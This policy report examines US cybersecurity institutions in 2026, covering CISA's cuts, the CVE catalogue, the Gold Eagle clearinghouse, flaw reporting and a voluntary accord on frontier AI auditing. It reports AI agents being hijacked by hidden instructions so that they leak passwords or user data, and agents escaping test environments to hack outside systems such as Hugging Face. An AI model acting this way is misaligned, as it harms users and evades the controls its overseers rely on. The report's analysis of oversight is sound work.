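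The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, passes warnings to about 18,000 state and local bodies, including schools, police forces and water utilities. CISA cut $10 million from the centre's federal funding in March 2025 and let the remaining funding agreement end on 30 September. The centre now charges for membership. A large state can easily pay the fee, but a small town's water utility, which depends most on others to notice an attack, may have no security budget.

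CISA's workforce shrank over the same months, from about 3,300 people in January 2025 to 2,540 at the end of May, according to the department's plan for that autumn's government shutdown. By December about 2,400 remained. Most of the heads of CISA's divisions and regional offices were among the early departures. The regional offices may be harder to rebuild than the divisions, because a utility is more likely to report something embarrassing to an official it has already met. The head count does not show how many of those who left worked on AI.

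CISA has also taken on new work. Days after the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, it issued a directive that gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws in their systems, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The directive applies only to federal agencies. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it in October. The force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups, which is much of what a convenor does.

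### Why the administration wanted a smaller CISA

Kristi Noem, the first homeland security secretary of Trump's second term, said at her confirmation hearing that CISA had strayed far from its mission and should be smaller. In its 2026 budget proposal, the White House asked for a cut of $491 million to the agency. It accused CISA of helping to censor Americans, objected to programmes that duplicated work elsewhere, and wanted the agency to concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure.

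The censorship complaint has a factual basis. During the 2020 election, local officials reported false claims about voting to CISA, which forwarded the reports to social media companies. The companies decided whether to remove the posts, but critics argue that a company will treat a message from a security agency as more than a suggestion. CISA had stopped forwarding reports by the 2022 elections. The later cuts went well beyond the staff who had done that work, and neither CIPAC nor the collaborative existed to police speech.

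Duplication is a better argument. The sharing centre's members benefited directly from its services, so it is reasonable to expect the richer ones to pay. CISA also said it would support states itself through grants, free tools and regional advisers, but this plan was less convincing because the agency was losing regional staff at the time.

The administration supported sharing threat information in principle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre, under the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI threats. In June 2026, the administration gave a closely related job to the Treasury.

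### The 2015 information-sharing act

The act's protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies could still share information during these periods, but the protections did not cover new sharing. Because automated systems send out details of attacks continuously and without legal review, a company has to decide in advance whether to switch them off if Congress lets the protections lapse.

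It is not clear how much harm the gaps did. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. The alliance's members are security companies that share information under standing rules, so they are among the least likely to stop. On 20 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Bureaucracy Times notes that the auditors listed long-term protection among 16 policy options but did not mention that the existing law was three weeks from expiry. Daniel and the experts may both be right, because sharing information is a core part of a security firm's business, unlike that of a hospital or an AI laboratory.

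The act also predates generative AI. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control. The hidden text that hijacked the hospital supplier's agent would probably count. An agent that breaks out of a test without an attacker is a harder case, since parts of the definition refer to malicious activity and nobody intended harm. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would add a definition of AI to the act and extend it through 2035, MeriTalk reports. It would also require the government to keep the ability to share threat information in real time.

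As of 4 December 2026, the act is in force and due to expire on 11 December. The House passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate's version failed a procedural vote that month by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Rand Paul's provision to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech has held up a separate long-term renewal. The provision stems from the same dispute as the cuts to CISA. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed a ten-year extension without it.

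On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first step towards a single large bill. The bill would extend government funding, which also runs out on 11 December, and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the parties were still negotiating and that Thune hoped to publish a text that weekend. Congress could therefore renew the act for ten years, extend it for a few more weeks or let it lapse a third time.

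The 2022 act that would require companies to report incidents cannot yet fill a gap in information sharing, because CISA's final rule under the act has been under review at the White House since 1 October.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to trusted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic says the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The restricted release was meant to let defenders find and fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

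The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Starting there made sense because one repair to an operating system can protect hundreds of millions of machines. OpenAI followed with a similar programme, Daybreak, for a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber.

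Federal agencies ran neither programme and, like companies in many industries, scrambled to get access to Mythos. CSIS concludes that the developers were setting the pace of national cybersecurity policy. The government did convene one group early, in April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model's capabilities.

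### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating that day, housed in the Treasury and supported by the Pentagon, the homeland security department and CISA.

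*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes how the clearinghouse works, based on a senior official's briefing to reporters. The clearinghouse first makes sure that participants are not wasting effort by scanning for or fixing the same flaws. It then checks that each reported flaw is real, and a team of government and industry engineers decides which ones to fix first.

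The ranking could be the most useful part. Suppose an AI model finds 1,000 flaws in the software that a utility uses, and the utility's engineers can fix ten a week. Fixing them all would take almost two years, and without a ranking, a flaw that attackers are already using might be fixed last. Removing duplicate scans is a less certain benefit, because a second scan by a different model may find flaws that the first missed.

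A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that security experts thought the government's promises for the initiative were overblown, but agreed that it could help organisations decide what to repair first. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws and to coordinate checks on scans, but it did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired, so outsiders could not tell how active the clearinghouse was. At the end of July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also considered key questions about the initiative unresolved.

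Gold Eagle's membership is not public either. AI and cybersecurity companies, banks and utilities are meant to use the platform. When asked which companies had joined, the White House described them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". The secrecy is partly justified, because a list would show attackers which organizations hold reports of unrepaired flaws. But without a public list, open-source maintainers have nothing to check an urgent message from Gold Eagle against, and outsiders cannot tell whether the leading AI developers take part.

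Putting the Treasury in charge has advantages. Its secretary already had close contacts with the AI companies, and banks are used to working with it. CSIS objects that most of the government's technical expertise on hacking is in the departments of defence and homeland security and the Office of the National Cyber Director, all of which the order limited to a consulting role. The Treasury also has far weaker ties with water companies and hospitals than with banks.

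### Who is invited, who is liable and who is left out

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners. A company can do this quickly, and it knows better than officials do which organisations could make good use of the model. It also has commercial reasons to favour some partners over others, and no obligation to explain why it refused one. The officials who choose Gold Eagle's participants answer to Congress, at least in principle, though this accountability is weaker while the list is secret. Participation in both is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent in June that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

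A company-run programme can set most of its terms by contract. Anthropic can require partners to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, and the partners can agree on who pays if someone leaks it. But a contract binds only its parties, so it cannot stop a customer or a regulator from suing. Partners who share details of an attack still need the 2015 act's protection.

Gold Eagle depends on the act even more heavily. In July, industry associations wrote to House leaders that the administration had described the clearinghouse as "fundamentally at risk" if the act were not extended, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). With a few exceptions, the act gives full liability protection only to reports that enter the government through the homeland security department's own system. A bank that reports a flaw directly to the Treasury would need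 to fit one of those exceptions. CISA may therefore remain the safest channel for reports to the clearinghouse, even though another department runs it. If a hurried repair shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital could seek compensation from the software's supplier, but the June order gives it no right to sue the government.

Organisations outside both programmes still benefit when a partner fixes software they also use, as long as they install the update. But attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. AI makes this comparison faster. Early warning therefore helps most where organisations are slow to install updates, and neither programme seems designed around those organisations.

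Both programmes also do little to help the victim of an attack that uses no new flaw. The hospital supplier in the example lost its passwords because its agent obeyed a web page. There may be no faulty code to send to Gold Eagle, and Anthropic may have no reason to hear of the attack unless the agent was running Claude. CISA's process covers this case if enough analysts remain to notice that four reports describe the same attack.

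In July 2026 hackers attacked water and wastewater systems in several states. Small utilities are the kind of member that MS-ISAC served for free until 2025, though nothing published shows that federal cuts made these attacks easier. Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said afterwards that shared reports let CISA and the FBI warn other potential victims before attackers reach them.

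The June order, as published by the White House, makes CISA responsible for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. CISA received this task after losing about 900 people and ending its support for the centre through which many of those utilities got their warnings.

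## The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities

When CISA warns a water utility about a software flaw, the utility has to know which flaw CISA means. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a shared number. CISA pays for the programme, and MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score and a list of affected products. The CVE contract came within a day of expiring in April 2025. A year later, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw.

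### From a finder to a scanner

Suppose a researcher discovers that a file-transfer program used by many hospitals accepts an empty password. She reports this privately to the supplier so that it can write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. If the supplier does not answer, or if several suppliers use the same faulty code, she can ask a coordinator such as CISA to step in. CISA moved its coordination work to its own platform on 17 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026).

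A CVE Numbering Authority then gives the flaw an identifier, made up of the letters CVE, the year and a serial number. Several hundred organisations have this role, many of them software companies that number the flaws in their own products. The authority publishes a short record that describes the flaw and lists the versions it affects.

The National Vulnerability Database copies the record within about an hour, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. NIST's analysts may then add a severity score from 0 to 10, which depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet. An empty password on an internet-facing program would score close to 10. The analysts also record the affected products under standard, machine-readable names.

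The hospital runs a scanner, a program that lists the software on its machines and compares the list with the database. If the scanner finds an affected version, it shows the CVE number and the score, and the hospital's engineers use the number to look up the supplier's fix. If the record has no machine-readable product name, the scanner may find no match, and the hospital gets no alert. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on such names, said that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack one (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

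Before the programme began in 1999, each security company used its own names for flaws. A bank with one company's scanner and another's firewall could not easily tell whether the firewall blocked a flaw that the scanner had found. With a shared number, the bank can find out in one search. It can also avoid counting a flaw three times when three tools report it. When CISA orders federal agencies to fix a flaw within three days, the agencies know from the number exactly which one to fix.

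The catalogue was never complete. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA told agencies this in August 2026 and gave flaws in individual websites and login systems as typical omissions. Leaving these out is mostly sensible, since other organisations do not need a catalogue number for a flaw that exists on only one website.

### The contract scare of April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the programme would lapse the next day. MeriTalk reported that MITRE had told members of the programme's board that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The old records would have survived and scanners would have kept working, but the list they relied on would have fallen further behind every day. The programme published about 130 records a day that year.

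CISA extended the contract that same evening. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and says that CISA used an option to continue it for 11 months, until 16 March 2026. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later insisted that there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem that CISA resolved before any lapse. He may well be right about the money, but users around the world learned of the problem a day before the deadline, and an administrative lapse would have stopped new records just as a lack of funds would have.

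Three alternatives appeared within weeks. Longtime members of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation on 16 April. Government Technology quotes its aim as securing the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence". The foundation proposed that a non-profit run the same catalogue with money from more than one government.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database on 13 May. It had been building the database for some time because a 2022 EU law required one. The database gives each flaw a European number, lists the CVE number beside it and adds information from suppliers and national response teams about fixes and attacks.

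The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg proposed a more radical change, the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE). Each organisation that joins receives its own prefix and can number flaws as it likes, without asking a central body for a block of numbers. The prefix prevents two organisations from issuing the same identifier by accident. GCVE reserves the prefix 0 for existing CVE numbers, so the new system can include the old catalogue.

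The feared repeat of the crisis did not happen in March 2026. According to longform.social (2026), the CVE board heard on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that date. CISA and MITRE have a new contract, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board has not seen its contents. Outsiders therefore cannot check when the next deadline falls or on what terms CISA could end the arrangement.

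*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by some lawmakers to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. CISA officials responded warily because rigid rules could make the programme slower to adapt, as *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August. A statute would make it harder to drop the programme by neglect, but it would not fill vacancies at CISA, which has another with the departure of Lindsey Cerkovnik, the official who led its response to vulnerabilities. Cerkovnik was due to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

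### The backlog at NIST

The National Vulnerability Database has had a more serious problem than the CVE contract, but it has received much less publicity. Its analysts fell behind in early 2024, and by that September the security company VulnCheck counted more than 18,000 records received since mid-February that NIST had not analysed. NIST (2026) reports that it analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But the CVE programme published about 48,000 that year, so the backlog probably still grew by several thousand.

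On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to those in critical software or software that the federal government uses. The rest are still listed, but they are labelled "Lowest Priority", and users who want one analysed have to request it by email. NIST also moved almost the whole backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This removes much of the backlog on paper, because those records no longer count as awaiting analysis.

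NIST's priorities are reasonable, because attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,685 entries in late August, and NIST has always analysed those first. But NIST's priorities favour software that the federal government uses. A niche program that runs pumps at small water utilities may not be used in federal offices or meet the definition of critical software, and NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not catch every flaw with a high potential impact.

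NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had already given one. This avoids duplicate work but removes a second opinion, and the numbering authority is often the company that makes the flawed product. *Policy Pulse* describes a case in which the company's first description was wrong. On 30 June 2026 the software company Citrix disclosed a flaw that it said could crash its products. On 14 August researchers at watchTowr Labs showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run any program on the machine without logging in. Customers who trusted the first description had given the flaw low priority for about six weeks, and by 26 August CISA was giving federal agencies three days to fix it. NIST's analysts might also have missed the error, but under the old system someone outside Citrix would at least have been expected to check Citrix's assessment.

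CISA's smaller programme, Vulnrichment, fills part of the gap by adding data to some records. Security companies sell fuller analysis, which large banks already buy, but the small organisations that relied on the free database are the least able to pay for it. In September NIST held a webinar on an AI agent that would do some of the analysts' work. In a request for views on *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, it also asked which tasks should go to AI and which should stay with people. An agent could plausibly match product names to a standard list, but a wrong match would be hard to notice because the scanner would usually report no problem.

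### What AI has done to the volume

By 18 September, more than 67,000 new CVE records had appeared in 2026, according to CISA's September white paper. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that CVEForecast.org projects about 96,000 by the end of the year, twice the total for 2025. If NIST's analysts only matched their record year, they would cover less than half of the projected total.

Most of the acceleration came after March. NIST says submissions in the first quarter were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, which implies about 180 records a day. To reach 67,000 by mid-September, the programme must have published close to 300 a day from April. This estimate is rough, but the change is too large for rounding to explain.

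(A more famous figure is probably wrong. NIST and CISA both say that submissions increased by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The programme published about 18,300 records in 2020, so the 2025 total was 263 per cent *of* the 2020 total, and the increase was about 163 per cent.)

AI is a likely cause of the jump, though the counts do not separate flaws found by AI tools from flaws found by people. The timing fits Anthropic's release of Mythos to its Project Glasswing partners in April, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) names the model as one contributor. Assigning numbers more freely also inflates the totals. Since 2024, for instance, the Linux kernel's developers have given a number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, but that practice began too early to explain a jump in the spring of 2026.

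A higher count can be good news, since a flaw with a number and a fix is better than one only an attacker knows about. But people still have to read the reports. Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber told IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that AI is "adding noise as well as signal" through reports that look credible and all need checking. He added that a cleaner catalogue does not reduce the number of flaws anyone has to fix.

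CISA's answer in the white paper is a "Quality Era", with better governance, wider participation, sturdier infrastructure and more complete records. These goals are reasonable, but the paper sets no targets or deadlines. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already measure many of the proposed indicators but does not publish them.

### Why flaws in AI models fit badly

The catalogue is based on the assumption that a flaw exists in a specific version of a product and that a new version removes it. Many flaws in AI systems do not fit this assumption. In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported one such flaw to xAI. According to *Policy Pulse*, Adversa's researchers hid instructions in encrypted text, so that filters could not read them, and got an AI agent to decode and follow them. The agent then sent the user's name, rough location and prompts to an outside server.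 xAI acknowledged the report but had given no further answer when Adversa published its findings eleven weeks later. The same method also worked on one mode of Google's Gemini, though much less often by August.

The table compares this attack with the hospital's empty-password flaw.

| Part of the process | Empty password | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One file-transfer program | Agents from at least two companies |
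| Affected versions | A fixed range, such as 2.0 to 2.4 | Hard to state, because the companies change hosted services continually |
| Severity | Works every time | Works some of the time |
| Fix | Customers install a new version | The companies change their own systems |
| Scanner | Finds the old version | Has nothing on the customer's machine to find |

The word "fixed" also becomes vague when an update only makes an attack less likely to succeed. If an update cuts an attack's success rate from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A catalogue entry that lists an affected version and a repaired version cannot show this remaining risk.

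The catalogue can still handle some AI flaws. In 2025 Microsoft gave a CVE number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal company data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft could identify one product, describe a recognisable theft of data and announce a repair. AI products as such are therefore less of a problem for the catalogue than behaviour that many models share and that no single update removes. Adversa's example falls between these two cases. The company argues that developers can stop the attack in the software around the model, in which case each developer could number and repair its own version. The catalogue would then hold several entries for what a defender would consider one method of attack.

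Many companies also refuse such reports or have no channel for receiving them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, was in scope in 71 per cent of cases, but jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safeguards, was in scope in only 27 per cent. Companies have some reason to exclude jailbreaks, because users find new ones constantly and a firm that paid for each might learn little. That reason is weaker for jailbreaks that unlock help with a weapon.

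### What FLARE-AI would add

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that the forms call for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, that only three systems accept anonymous reports, and that developers rarely seem to pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn several developers therefore has to find each one's reporting channel and fill in a separate form.

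The proposal is a single open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, since merely holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that apply. Six answers are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including the model's version and how they accessed it.

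FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other computers can read. The reporter can keep the file or send it in one step to developers, security agencies and public databases. When a report names a model, the system adds the relevant recipients. Adversa could have sent one report to xAI, Google and CERT, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers at both companies would have had the same facts on the same day, and CERT would have known which companies to follow up with.

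The FLARE-AI form makes it easier to reach a company but cannot make the company respond, so it would not have made xAI reply. It keeps no central record, so thieves cannot steal details of unrepaired flaws from one, but this also means that it is not a catalogue. Each recipient would still file the report in its own system. Longpre and colleagues had early users test the form on real flaws, then corrected the confusing terms and missing options those users found. No one has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

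### Could anyone take over the catalogue?

The CVE Foundation looks like the easiest replacement for CISA as the programme's sponsor. According to Energy Central's opinion piece *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, all the foundation's directors sit on the CVE board, some have served for decades, and governments and companies have promised it enough money to increase MITRE's contract. It therefore has the expertise, and having several funders would make it less dependent on one country's politics. But it is easier to promise money while CISA is still paying for the programme. The foundation also does not control the contract, which CISA intends to keep.

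CISA wants the programme to stay in public hands, with neutral stewardship and free data, SecurityWeek reports. The foundation is a non-profit and also wants free data, so the two disagree mainly about who should govern the catalogue. A foundation that depended on software companies could come under pressure to number their flaws slowly or leave some out. But CISA has lost staff and nearly let the programme's contract lapse, which weakens its claim to be the safer choice.

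The EU's database has public money and a legal basis, and since September 2026 it can draw on mandatory reports from manufacturers, which the American programme lacks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers that sell in the EU must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and follow up with details within 72 hours. European officials should therefore hear of some attacks that nobody would have reported voluntarily. They cannot always publish what they hear, since an early entry would help other attackers. Most of the database's contents still come from CVE records, so if the American programme stopped, the EU database would keep working but lose its main source.

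GCVE is the best protection against another lapse because it does not depend on any single contract. Its drawback is that nobody decides whether two reports describe the same flaw. For example, a numbering body in the United States might record one flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a program, while a European body, working from a different researcher's report, records the same faulty code as two flaws in versions 2.0 to 2.6. A hospital running version 2.5 with a scanner that reads only the American list would get no alert. A clinic running version 2.3 with a scanner that reads both lists would get three alerts, and its engineers would have to work out that one repair resolves all three.

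GCVE and the EU database both reduce this danger by listing CVE numbers alongside their own, which works well for flaws that already have one. But when two systems record a new flaw under different names, someone has to compare the reports and link them. With close to 300 new records a day, that work requires a permanent staff, and none of the alternatives has yet shown that it could pay for one without the American programme to build on.

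## The White House accord and the use of private auditors

CISA still pays for the public catalogue of software flaws, but the administration relies mostly on AI developers to arrange checks on themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company is to work with an outside auditor of its choice. Researchers have planned private auditing in some detail, but most of the safeguards in their plans need a law or an institution that does not yet exist.

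### Four layers of control and their deadlines

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also keep models from hacking outside systems, as several companies' models had done in the months before.
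2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a company has software meant to stop test agents from contacting outside addresses. The internal team might release a harmless agent every week to see whether the software stops it. The auditor would check that the team ran those tests, then try its own ways of getting past the software. If a fault found in March was still there in May, the board committee would ask why. This is a sensible design, similar to how public companies check their accounts.

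On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for some of these steps, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls into effect. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee "will aim" to hold a meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. If the auditor spent that month commenting on drafts, it would later be auditing rules it had helped to write.

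The government has not appointed a common auditor or prescribed a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both an accountancy firm that checks whether staff followed a written procedure and a research group that tries to break the controls. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four points mention no recipient outside the company, so a signatory could keep every promise without publishing anything.

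The same committee is the only body with a date for reviewing compliance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it would risk FTC action. Proving that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls would be much harder.

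President Biden obtained similar promises in 2023, including external security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not prove that they had stopped. FedScoop also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but said public reporting of what systems can do needed more work. This gap is unsurprising because companies gain little from such reporting.

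The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and an informal agreement with the president does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

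Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has no defined role alongside the private auditors.

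The Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and recommend what part the federal government should play in oversight. Its report is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, which is the day after the companies' last deadline. The Force could base its advice on whether the companies did what they promised. The accord has no actual supervisor, but members of the Force come closest to that role because they attended the meeting that set the dates.

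Clayton's position is stricter than the accord's text. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials had told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He also rejected the excuse that an agent had acted by itself, telling developers that "if your product does that, you are responsible."

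But he doesn't seem eager for new laws. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. The Force's charter also warns against overregulation.

### A self-regulatory organisation

Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so he knows the model that the AI companies want to copy, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it and the SEC supervises it.

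In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved itself, developers would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator along these lines.

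OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The laboratories had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Clayton may let the industry set up such a body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

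Without the SEC, FINRA would be a much weaker organisation. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. By contrast, a developer that the AI authority expelled could carry on selling its models. The authority could still write useful standards, perhaps sooner than NIST. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) allows such bodies a narrow role but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

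The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, raises a security problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The article also proposes that neutral funders pay for the standards that define "safe", while the industry pays for shared testing tools. That is a good rule, because a company has far more to gain from a lenient standard than from a faulty tool that every evaluator uses and can check.

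### How an audit of a frontier developer would work

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The accord does not include social harms.

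The auditor would examine the whole company. Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Testing the models would have shown that they were good at hacking. To discover that they might escape, the auditor would also have had to inspect the closed test environment, ask who could switch off the safeguards, and read the logs to see whether anyone had followed up earlier irregular activity. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the danger, because the agents escaped during an internal test.

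Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit result. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to private information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. By level 4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

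Auditors need deep access that does not create new leaks. Some members of an audit team could read sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive for them to read, although an auditor would want to know whose system it was. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds. For example, a finding that agents cannot leave a test environment would lapse when the company replaced the software that confines them.

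Current practice is at level 1 at best. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers that grant more access do so under custom contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR and Redwood accepted limits of this kind when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor hired this December will be able to rule out deception by its client. Several employees of organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the paper. They would benefit from more demand for audits, which makes their modest view of what auditors can do today easier to believe.

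### Embedded evaluators and the state laws

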